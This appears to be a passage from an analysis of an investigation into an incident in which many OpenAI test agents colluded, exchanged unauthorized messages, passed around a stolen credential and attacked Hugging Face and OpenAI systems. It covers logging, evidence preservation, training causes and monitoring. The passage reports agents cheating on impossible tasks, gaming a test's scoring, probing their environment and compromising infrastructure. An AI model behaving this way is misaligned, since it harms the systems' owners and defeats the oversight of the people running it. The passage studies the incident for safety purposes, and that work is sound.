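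As with shared notes, the logs have to record reads as well as writes, or they will show which agent posted a stolen credential but not which agent picked it up. Each agent also needs its own login. Before July, OpenAI had many test agents share a single login for the service they used to exchange messages, which makes agents hard to tell apart in a log.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity fell sharply, a day before Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents. The investigators think something outside the agents probably stopped them, but could not establish what. Without a record of why the agents stopped, readers of the report cannot tell how far the attack would have gone if the coordinators had kept running.

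Storage is a small part of the cost. At about four bytes per token, 1,300 transcripts of 2 million tokens each come to roughly 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Recording tens of thousands of agents would cost more, but still far less than the $400,000 the analysis cost.

Incident responders also have to save evidence before they repair anything. When OpenAI took a compromised system offline on July 5, it kept a copy of the storage and then built a replacement. The replacement started without the agents' earlier messages, which would have been lost without that copy. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

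### Questions about cause

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, the collaboration between agents, and whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. The investigators answered the last question with a fairly clear yes. Impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and because so many agents ran at once with large budgets, they could find each other and work together for days.

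The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behavior or how to correct it. Nor did it cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded events before June 26 and after July 13, although agents had exchanged unauthorized messages during training since May and continued to attack OpenAI's own systems until July 19.

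OpenAI reports that the main model had sometimes received a reward in training after it probed parts of its environment unrelated to its task, and that such probing became more common during at least one training run. In a run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that the habit of unauthorized communication spread from training in which agents were supposed to collaborate through an official tool. This explanation is specific and plausible, but a rise during training does not show which part of the training caused it, and OpenAI's report describes no experiment that trained a model without the suspected part.

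Outsiders could not run that experiment either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes METR's general request that investigators be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff, search the training data and ideally test what happens when parts of that data are removed. In this case, investigators could interview staff and eventually received a nearly complete set of transcripts. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and had no access to the training data.

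Running the model matters because a first reading of its motives is often wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool and disobeyed when that tool stopped working properly. This looked like deliberate deception, but the behavior disappeared once the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed. In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated by copying answers from its practice problems. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so, which suggests poor judgment more than intent.

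OpenAI has run some tests of this kind itself. It reports that models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the software and instructions that its products use. It also reports that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI expanded that monitoring after studying this attack, so they are weaker evidence about a different kind of attack.

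The two reports also differ on the agents' main motive. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an analyst classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and about 30 to get solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check the classification, which relied on the agents' stated reasons. A better test would be to tell new agents exactly how the scoring works, in a securely isolated copy of the environment, and see whether they still look for a way into Hugging Face. That would require the main model, which OpenAI has encrypted and says it has closed to its own researchers.
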